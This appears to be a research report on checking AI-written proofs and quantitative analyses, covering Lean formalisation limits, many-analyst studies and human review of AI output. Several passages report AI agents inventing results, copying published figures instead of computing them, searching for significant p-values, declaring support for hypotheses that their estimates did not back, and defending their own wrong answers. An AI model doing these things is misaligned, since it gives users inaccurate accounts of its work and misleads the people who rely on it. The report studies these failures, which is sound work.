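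The Lean proof covers the exponent but not everything in the November paper, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The paper allows algorithms to divide, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Lean proof also leaves out the paper's lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each matrix size. An outside group has since rebuilt the proof and run it through two separate checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted all 95,910 declarations, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

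OpenAI's papers without Lean proofs have been less reliable. Maier reports that in October the company withdrew three of them, all in algebraic geometry, after a sign error was found. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error.

### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement, its definitions and its axioms match what the author meant. A mismatch is a specification error, as with the correct answers to unintended questions in the Erdős study. In the Computational Complexity blog post *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch sees such errors, rather than bugs in Lean, as the main issue.

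Axioms are the easiest part of a Lean proof to inspect, because Lean can list them. Mintpath's software package *p-neq-np-lean* is advertised as a machine-verified proof that P and NP differ. It has no unproved placeholders, but it adds two axioms, which its author describes as classical results. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so the package proves only that P and NP differ if both axioms are true as written.

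Definitions can differ from ordinary usage in ways that are hard to notice. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. If the clinic's analysis used natural numbers to calculate savings, a replacement freezer that cost more to run would show a saving of zero instead of a loss.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook statement that an AI agent translated incorrectly into Lean. The textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse. The agent's version omitted this assumption, and Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the formal statement is false.

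Errors in formal statements are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 398 defects that a program could prove, such as false theorems and conditions that contradict each other. This count does not give an error rate, because many problems appear in several versions and programs miss most errors of meaning.

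Careful human work has errors too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements of 50 recent theorems by hand, then reviewed each one. They had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 statements. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

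Zhang and colleagues measured how often models make these mistakes, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful to the original. Human reviewers examined the 67 valid statements that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful, so at least 27% of the agent's valid statements misrepresented the original.

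Letting the agent see Lean's error messages and try again raised the share of statements that Lean accepted by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional ones. Retries correct only the errors that the check detects, so an agent can keep revising a statement until Lean accepts it, even if the revisions change its meaning.

Newer models did much better on the same textbooks without any tools. GPT-6 Astra produced valid Lean for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. Two AI reviewers classified only one of Astra's statements and three of Opus's as mistranslated. This may undercount the errors, because the reviewers checked only statements that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and they had missed about one error in six in an earlier comparison with human reviewers. The newer models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

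A checked proof also does not show that the written argument it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write that argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

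The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The researchers do not claim that the paper's estimate is wrong, but anyone who reuses it relies on a result that Lean has not checked. Anthropic acknowledged the same limit in its 3-SAT paper. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the paper says that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one and that the match was not checked mechanically.

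Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect general translator, but it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

Translation can also make a check reject correct work. In a trial, *LeanSide* (2026), a system that uses Lean to check proofs students write in ordinary language, reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs.

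### What a program can check in a regression

Most quantitative analyses make claims about the world, and a proof can establish such claims only under assumptions. Suppose a health authority wants to know whether new freezers reduce vaccine wastage at its clinics. A language model fits the regression y = a + bx, where y is the percentage of vaccine a clinic wastes and x is 1 for clinics with new freezers and 0 for the others. The regression program chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared errors. Because x takes only two values, b equals the average wastage at clinics with new freezers minus the average at the others.

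Now suppose that a new freezer really cuts wastage by 1 percentage point and trained staff cut it by 4. If 80% of the clinics with new freezers have trained staff, compared with 30% of the others, the regression gives:

b = −1 − 4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = −3

The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is three times the freezers' true effect, because it also includes half the effect of training.

| Part of the analysis | What a program can check | What remains open |
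|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing entries, impossible values, totals | Whether clinics recorded wastage correctly |
| Calculation | Whether a and b minimise the squared errors | Nothing, given the data and the formula |
| Method | A proof that b is right on average if the groups are otherwise comparable | Whether they are comparable |
| Report | Whether the stated figure matches the output | Whether the freezers caused the difference |

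Adding staff training to the regression would solve the problem in this example, but only if the authority had recorded it and the analyst had thought to include it. Such choices can change the result even when every calculation is right. Lean could verify the theorem behind the method, but the two groups of clinics would still differ.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Mechanical checks could cause such a gap because they let a model retry until it succeeds, and because they provide accurate, easy-to-compute rewards for reinforcement learning. METR's results fit this view, since models that could complete long tasks scored by a program still produced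 no useful designs for new tests of AI systems.

Progress in formalisation is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument. No program can decide whether a formal statement means the same as a sentence in a textbook, yet models have become much better at translating such sentences accurately. When GPT-5.2 translated the textbook statements without tools, reviewers found errors in 7 of its 54 valid statements, or 13%. The error rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were 0.5% and 1.4%, on about four times as many valid statements. The audit by Browning and colleagues is further evidence, since the models found mistakes that experts had missed in their own review.

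However, both tasks are close to formal mathematics, where models have had a lot of practice with automatic checks. Once a model has pointed out that a theorem is misstated, a mathematician can also usually confirm the error quickly, for instance by trying the zero matrix. There is no comparably quick way to confirm that clinics with new freezers are otherwise like those without, so progress on formal statements may not carry over to that kind of judgment.

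## Errors in AI-written quantitative analyses

Besides running the regression, someone in the vaccine freezer study had to choose the question, collect and clean the data, and decide what the result meant. AI agents can now do all of these tasks. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists said they regularly used coding agents.

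### From the question to the write-up

Errors can enter the freezer analysis at any stage, and many leave no trace in the finished report.

| Stage | How an error might enter | What a reader of the report can see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The authority cares about doses lost, but the agent studies the percentage wasted | The measure, if the report defines it |
| Data | The file omits clinics that have closed | Usually nothing |
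| Cleaning | The agent reads 99, the code for "not recorded", as 99% wastage | Nothing, unless the report lists its cleaning steps |
| Model | The regression leaves out staff training | The variables included, but the reader must notice what is missing |
| Computation | The program matches clinics with the wrong freezers | Nothing, unless the result looks implausible |
| Interpretation | The report treats a difference between unlike clinics as an effect of the freezers | The faulty argument |
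| Write-up | The summary gives a figure from an earlier run | Nothing, without the program's output |

Some choices in an analysis change the result without being errors. Suppose clinics with new freezers waste 4% of their vaccine on average. Among five clinics with older freezers, four waste 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and the fifth wastes 30% because of a power cut. If the agent includes the fifth clinic, the older freezers average 10% and the difference is 6 percentage points. If it drops that clinic as an outlier, the difference is 1 point. Either choice is defensible, because power cuts are unusual but new freezers may keep vaccine colder during one. If the report gives only one of these figures, readers can't see how much the result depends on a single clinic.

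Published papers leave out many such choices. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study of immigration and support for welfare. With the original code, the agents reproduced all of them. With the data and a description of the methods, they got the sign and statistical significance right for 69% and 78% of the coefficients, but matched the exact figures about 1% of the time or less. One reason was that the survey file used 999,996 for people who had not stated their income, and the paper did not explain how these entries were handled.

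In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some AI analysts wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others repeated published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. The researchers therefore had another model review the full log of every run.

### The task of 164 research teams

In a project published in 2024, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of European shares. Each hypothesis was that some feature of the market had not changed over time. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave GPT-5.2 this task in 158 separate runs. The model never saw the trading data, which were confidential, but it received the same instructions as the teams and a description of the data. It wrote code that the three researchers' software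 ran locally, and revised the code if it failed.

The table gives the estimated change per year. The realized spread is roughly what a dealer earns on a trade, measured against the market price shortly afterward.

| Feature of the market | Median, AI / humans | Width of the middle 80% of estimates, AI / humans | Median after mapping, AI / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2% / −1.1% | 7.5 / 27.3 points | 3.5% / −4.8% |
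| Realized spread | −0.2% / 0.0% | 25.7 / 28.4 points | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7% / −3.3% | 0.1 / 3.7 points | −3.8% / −3.3% |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8% / 0.1% | 16.2 / 27.1 points | 2.6% / 0.5% |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5% / 0.0% | 120.2 / 2.5 points | −0.5% / −0.6% |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0% / 0.0% | 11.5 / 248.5 points | 0.1% / −4.4% |

The middle 80% of AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of human estimates on five of the six hypotheses. The overall distributions also differed significantly on every hypothesis except the one about the realized spread.

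The last column comes from a second comparison. Huang and colleagues listed the main choices in each analysis, recorded which options each run or team chose, and looked up the estimate that a standard implementation of those options gives. The AI and human distributions still differed on all six hypotheses after this step. The medians stayed close on the two simplest questions, clients' share of volume and their use of market orders, but moved apart on three of the four complex ones. The medians had opposite signs on market efficiency.

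Mapping isolates the effect of choices, but it also removes coding mistakes. A tenth of the AI runs reported that clients' use of market orders, measured as a share of their trades, was growing by 120% a year or more. No share can more than double every year for long, so these figures probably come from mistakes in calculation or units. After mapping, all the AI estimates for this hypothesis were between −1.1% and −0.1%. The AI runs therefore made very similar choices but did not always carry them out correctly.

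### The choices behind the difference

The AI runs rarely varied their approach. The table shows what they and the human teams did to test market efficiency.

| Choice | AI runs | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Left outliers untreated | 100% | 66% |
| Kept the opening and close of trading | 100% | 76% |
| Fitted a straight trend line | 100% | 36% |
| Averaged relative changes | 0% | 58% |
| Used daily figures | 1% | 32% |
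| Used yearly figures | 75% | 45% |

To see which choices mattered most, Huang and colleagues multiplied the difference in the median estimate associated with each option by the difference in how often AI runs and humans chose it. Analyses that fitted a trend line had a median estimate 2.22 higher, and AI runs chose this option 64 percentage points more often than humans did, for a score of 1.42. Leaving outliers alone scored only 0.20. These scores don't isolate the effect of each choice, because analysts often make certain choices together. But they suggest that the way of measuring a trend shifted the AI estimates far more than leaving outliers alone did.

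Fitting a trend line was often a better choice than averaging relative changes. If a measure falls from 100 to 50 and returns to 100, it has not changed overall, but its two relative changes (−50% and +100%) average +25%. Averaging daily changes and scaling them up to a year can make such distortions enormous. On market efficiency, a tenth of the human teams made choices that imply a change of −13,894% a year or lower. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean any departure from human practice, and they describe the use of a trend line as a benevolent one.

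The model may have ignored outliers because it could not see the data. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar experiment with 150 Claude Code agents that could inspect the data, and 15% of them trimmed or limited extreme values. The model's other habits are harder to explain by a lack of access to the data, because all 150 agents also fitted trend lines and none averaged relative changes. However, the example in the agents' instructions may have encouraged both choices.

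### Why agreement among AI analyses is weak evidence

As with voting, repeated analyses help only if their errors differ. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus an error b that all the runs share and a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n runs is:

b² + σ²/n

If every run shares a bias of b = 3 and has independent random error with standard deviation σ = 1, a single run has an expected squared error of 10. Averaging 158 runs reduces it only to 9.006. The runs would cluster around a value that is wrong by 3, and a reader could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

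Gao and Xiao found that AI agents reached opposite conclusions about trading volume depending on how they measured it. They asked the agents whether daily volume in SPY, a fund that tracks large American companies, had changed from 2015 to 2024, but did not specify a measure. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Estimates within each group agreed closely, with the middle half falling within a range of 0.25 percentage points. Both answers can be right, because the share price roughly doubled over the period.

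To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio, which compares price movements over short and long periods. Of the 100 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 instead measured how well one price movement predicts the next. A user who runs only one model may never see this disagreement.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise each report. The agents made many changes, but their estimates stayed about as spread out as before. When the agents next saw the five highest-rated reports, their estimates converged sharply on some questions. Much of this convergence was imitation. On trading volume, where the five reports used different measures, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore even weaker evidence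 than agreement among separate runs.

AI analyses can vary more than this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues also had Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent made 20 runs. The researchers scored how similar the choices behind pairs of statistical models were, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The median score was about 0.45 for both Claude Code and a sample of 20 human teams, but 0.70 for Codex. Claude Code was therefore as varied as the people by this measure, and it tried more than three times as many statistical models per run. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the finance study, these agents could see the data and search the web, but the language models and the question also differed, so the cause of the greater variety is unclear.

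### Accuracy when the answer is known

Studies with many analysts compare people and AI without a known right answer. Other tests use tasks that researchers have already solved. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) built 35 such tasks from the American Community Survey for *Trusting your LLM*, a study for Mathematica, a research company that evaluates public policy. Each survey respondent has a weight, which is the number of people they represent, so an analyst who ignores the weights gets the wrong population figures even if the arithmetic is right.

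When models could run code on the data, they got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right, depending on the model. The models differed more on tasks about cause and effect, where ChatGPT 5.1 got every answer right. Without code or data, errors were often large enough to change a decision. Poorly labelled variables and vague documentation also made all the models less accurate. The test covers few tasks, and the published summary gives no human score.

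Agents do well when they can follow an existing analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce. They had selected results that came out the same in three manual runs, so the scores measure the agents' ability, not the reliability of social science.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
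|---|---|---|
| Single results correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every result correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Results for which the agent produced no answer | 0% | 17.8% |

If errors were independent, then with about four results per paper, Claude Code would get every result right in 76% of papers and Codex in 15%. Claude Code's actual rate was close to this, but Codex's was much higher because its failures were concentrated in particular papers. Many of these failures came from missing software or from file locations that existed only on the original author's computer. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong.

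Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Working only from the replication files, both agents recognised this every time. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases, they tended to take the expected numbers from the paper. When a prompt told the agents to choose results close to the published ones, the rates were 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but an agent that has read the published results is not an independent check on them.

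### Searching for a significant result

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so when there is no real effect, one test chosen in advance gives a false positive 5% of the time. If an analyst runs m independent tests and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, the chance of a false positive rises to 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 60% for 18 tests.

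Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether agents search in this way. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and gave the programme no effect on any of them. They told agents to explore the data as they saw fit and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

| Agent | Reports of a significant effect |
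|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

To find a significant effect 98% of the time by chance alone, an analyst would have to pick the best of about 76 independent tests. GPT-6-Luna came close to that rate on real data, reporting a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets. The researchers had taken these data from three published economics studies and replaced the treatment with a meaningless one.

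The agents' code worked properly. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new data with no effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, as expected from correct tests. The false positives came from choosing an analysis after looking at the results, which checking the final calculation cannot reveal. The prompt asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so a careful reader might have had some warning. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because the set of tests they adjusted for depended on the data.

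The researchers' remedy is to run the agent again on many random parts of the data. They sort these parts by whether the original analysis gives a p-value at least as low there as it did on the full data. Let p be the reported p-value, a₁ the share of favourable parts on which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and a₀ the share of the other parts on which it does so. The corrected value is:

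p × a₁ / [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

If the agent's choice does not depend on the results, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants and found that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable parts and 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.043.

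In the simulated trial, the correction reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. But it takes hundreds or thousands of extra runs and misses more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the test chosen in advance. If the user can state the analysis before the agent sees the data, doing so takes fewer runs and is more likely to detect a real effect.

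How much agents search for significant results depends on the model and the task. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to report the most significant result, explaining that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. Its choice of analysis did not appear to depend on the results, although the same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials. Newer models are also harder to influence in other ways. When Gunsilius and colleagues assigned agents a political view on immigration, 13 of 18 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with an anti-immigration view found significant results that supported it, but no Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna agents with that view did.

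A prompt can also change the conclusion while leaving the estimates almost unchanged. In the immigration study, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the share of its estimates that significantly supported it rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. For Codex, the share of runs declaring support rose from 15% to 25%, which could be chance. Under this prompt, Claude Code cited a rule it had set in advance for judging the hypothesis in only 2 of its 20 conclusions, compared with 10 before. Someone who received only the report would not know about this instruction, but a table of all the estimates would show them how weakly the estimates supported the conclusion.

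### AI in professional reports

In ordinary work, people usually combine AI output with their own judgment. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied 46,853 reports on companies by American financial analysts from 2022 to 2024 in *Generative AI for Analysts*. After the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform in December 2023, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more information sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more methods of analysis, compared with other reports. They also appeared sooner after companies announced their earnings.

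However, the earnings forecasts in these reports became less accurate on average, relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model using the same information did not become less accurate, so the researchers conclude that busy analysts had more material than they could process. The researchers observed which reports cited FactSet but not who used the assistant, so the link to AI is indirect. The result is still evidence against judging a report by how much information it contains.

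A review by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government contained more obvious errors. The government paid about A$440,000 for the 237-page review of the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the employment department published the review in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it attributed a nonexistent book to one of his colleagues. Rudge found about 20 errors in all, including references to invented research and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the media.

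In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a model from OpenAI. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed, while Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations based on such a method. The known errors do not settle this disagreement. Anyone can check whether a cited book exists, but neither finding an invented one nor correcting the references shows whether the rest of the analysis is right.

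### Human analysts as the baseline

Human analyses contain serious errors too. In the finance study by Huang and colleagues, one human team reported that clients' realized spreads were changing by −6,275,383% a year, while the lowest AI estimate was −96%. The AI runs had less extreme minimum and maximum estimates than the human teams on most hypotheses, although they did much worse on the one about clients' use of market orders. The human medians barely changed when the comparison included only the eight teams with the best credentials, code and reviews, so weak teams do not explain why the typical AI and human estimates differed.

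People's views can also affect their results. Among the 73 teams that studied immigration, those opposed to immigration tended to find more negative effects than those in favour. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found no such shift in either agent's estimates when they told it to hold an anti-immigration view. The agents' estimates were also close to the human teams' estimates on most outcomes. The human teams' conclusions, like Claude Code's, often did not closely match their results. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

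These comparisons show that AI analyses can resemble competent human work and avoid some human mistakes. They can't show whether the AI or human analyses are more accurate, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social policy. The tests with known answers don't settle the question either. Gunsilius and colleagues did not ask human researchers for a compelling finding in the same simulated data, so it is unknown whether people would have reported fewer false effects.

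AI has a clearer advantage in cost and speed. In the experiment by Gao and Xiao, the median first analysis cost $3.17 and took 53 minutes, whereas the 164 human teams had spent a combined 27 person-years on theirs, by estimate. At that price, a user can have AI analyse the same question with different measures, models and treatments of outliers, and check whether the conclusion holds. But the user has to specify these alternatives, because the AI may make the same choices each time it is given the same prompt.

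## Whether human readers find the errors

The last check on an AI-written analysis is usually a person who reads it. In the Deloitte case, a reader who happened to know the supposed author of a nonexistent book exposed the invented references. Few readers happen to have such knowledge. Several experiments have measured how many errors people find when they look for them.

### Business readers and AI-written analyses

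Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked in programming or data science. Each read Llama-3.1-70B's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company. The model wrote and ran code, and the participants saw a plain-language account of its methods and results.

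The conditions should have helped participants find mistakes. Every task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. The model made enough errors on its own, so the researchers did not plant any. The table lists four of the model's errors.

| Task | Flaw in the analysis | Knowledge needed to notice it | Readers who found it |
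|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | General critical thinking | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | Marketing | Fewer than half |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | It never tried going beyond past levels, for example of advertising | General critical thinking | None |
| Add variables that help predict sales | It left out useful ones | Marketing or data analysis | None |

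The first three required no technical knowledge. Participants could criticise technical material, and 72% of the flaws they reported involved it, but no flaw was obvious to all of them. They noticed faulty statements more often than missing ones. AI reviewers may share this weakness. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that every AI system missed were all omissions.

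Virk and Liu then tried new versions of the analyses on 18 other people. When the text set out the model's steps clearly, 8 of 9 readers noticed that the model had tested only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only 4 of 9 did, and some readers found the alternatives too technical. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance. Some of the flaws are matters of opinion, such as an error measure that was hard to interpret, so the study gives no overall detection rate. But its readers had more warning and more incentive to find flaws than most people have at work.

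### Finding a wrong step

Readers do better when they can see the whole argument, but they still miss many errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates AI-written solutions, each four to seven steps long, to school arithmetic problems. When the solutions were in plain text, the students judged 73.5% of them correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time.

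Nine in ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Students who read the solutions as plain text scored 73.5%, which means they accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong ones. An interactive diagram linking each value to the steps that used it raised the score to 85.6%.

Students took about a minute per solution in either format. At that pace, reading a 1,000-step chain once would take around three hours, even if the reader never lost focus.

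### Source documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids that software could offer a reader. They had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had only an AI explanation.

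| Aid | Time per answer | Judgments that were right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 89% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 91% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 79% |

The last three columns are calculated from the paper's averages for accuracy and acceptance. People given the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people given the article. Their checking raised the share of correct answers only from 70% to 79%.

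Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly every answer do well when most answers are correct. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The readers did not notice it either. All three groups were equally confident in their judgments, and the explanation group trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the others did.

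The aid made little difference for short answers such as a location. For lists and summaries, readers given the explanation were significantly less accurate than those given the whole article. The participants were members of the public reading popular science, and the explanation group could not open the article. A professional with both the explanation and the article might do better.

### Why the author's explanation is a poor aid

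The people in the third group expected a different AI to check each answer. The researchers had instead asked the model that wrote the answers to justify them. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes objected, but it often defended the answer.

An explanation helps a reader catch errors only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. A model that has not detected its mistake will usually explain the wrong answer as fluently as a correct one. In the clinic's estimate, for example, an explanation that started from the mistaken 30 kilowatts would be sound from there on.

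By the measure used earlier for self-verification, when a reader with the AI explanation accepted an answer, the odds that it was correct rose by a factor of about 1.6. The factor was about 3.5 for readers with the article and about 4.4 for readers with the passages. The model did not write the article, so the article's text did not change to fit a wrong answer.

Step-by-step explanations can still be useful because readers can check each step, but the explanations will omit anything the model failed to consider.

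### Forms of human review that work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. They showed different groups of people different parts of its output and asked them to judge sentences written by Gemini. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

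Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker's verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the checker was right, but made people less accurate than unaided readers where it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no significant difference in either case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's top two answers likewise raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.

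With the quotations, individuals judged 75.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, while the majority of about six people was right on 84.5%. Each person made only about 15 judgments an hour, so six people would spend a combined total of about 24 minutes on a single sentence.

Jain and colleagues reduced the amount of human review by sending people only the sentences on which the checker was unsure. Across all 1,918 sentences, this combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone and 80.6% for a majority of unaided people. By these figures, about 168 sentences were still misjudged, and no person had reviewed about 125 of them because the checker had been confident. Selective review therefore depends on how well the system chooses which sentences people see.

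The best form of help also changed with experience. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

### What experts look at

Experts who use AI on their own data rarely rely on its explanation alone. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues watched ten researchers use Claude Science, Anthropic's software for scientific analysis, for about an hour each. Spatial biologists study how cells are arranged in tissue, and much of their analysis starts from microscope images.

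| What they used to check the work | Occasions | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw or processed images | 101 | 10 |
| The agent's explanation | 50 | 10 |
| Plots and tables | 33 | 9 |
| Code | 31 | 8 |
| Comments from a built-in AI reviewer | 18 | 7 |
| Their own knowledge of the data | 14 | 5 |

All ten said that an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see. Yet about half of their inspections were glances, including 13 of the 18 looks at the AI reviewer's comments. Hugie and colleagues recorded someone recomputing a number only twice.

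Good evidence could take time to obtain. One researcher asked the agent to open its results in napari, an image viewer, and had a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. The agent had also flagged some unusually large cells, and the same researcher's expertise misled them into attributing the size to the type of tissue. The cells appeared large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries. Another researcher suspected an error, compared the output with the raw image and found that the agent had been right.

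The study does not say what share of errors the experts caught, because Hugie and colleagues did not judge whether the analyses were correct.

### How often people check

Most people say they check AI output, but surveys rarely establish how. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. Only a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

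Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues warn that this may let through errors that are hard to spot. Some people did not check because checking would use up the time they had saved.

Commercial surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. In one by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, 35% of more than 1,000 employed Americans said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026). In one commissioned by the AI company UnlikelyAI, 99% of 1,000 British decision-makers said they spent at least some time each week checking (Onrec, *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*). Nearly nine in ten of about 400 engineers and engineering students told Omni Calculator that they verify results (Allwork.Space, *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It*, 2026). The surveys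 asked different people different questions, and a "check" can mean anything from a glance to redoing the work.

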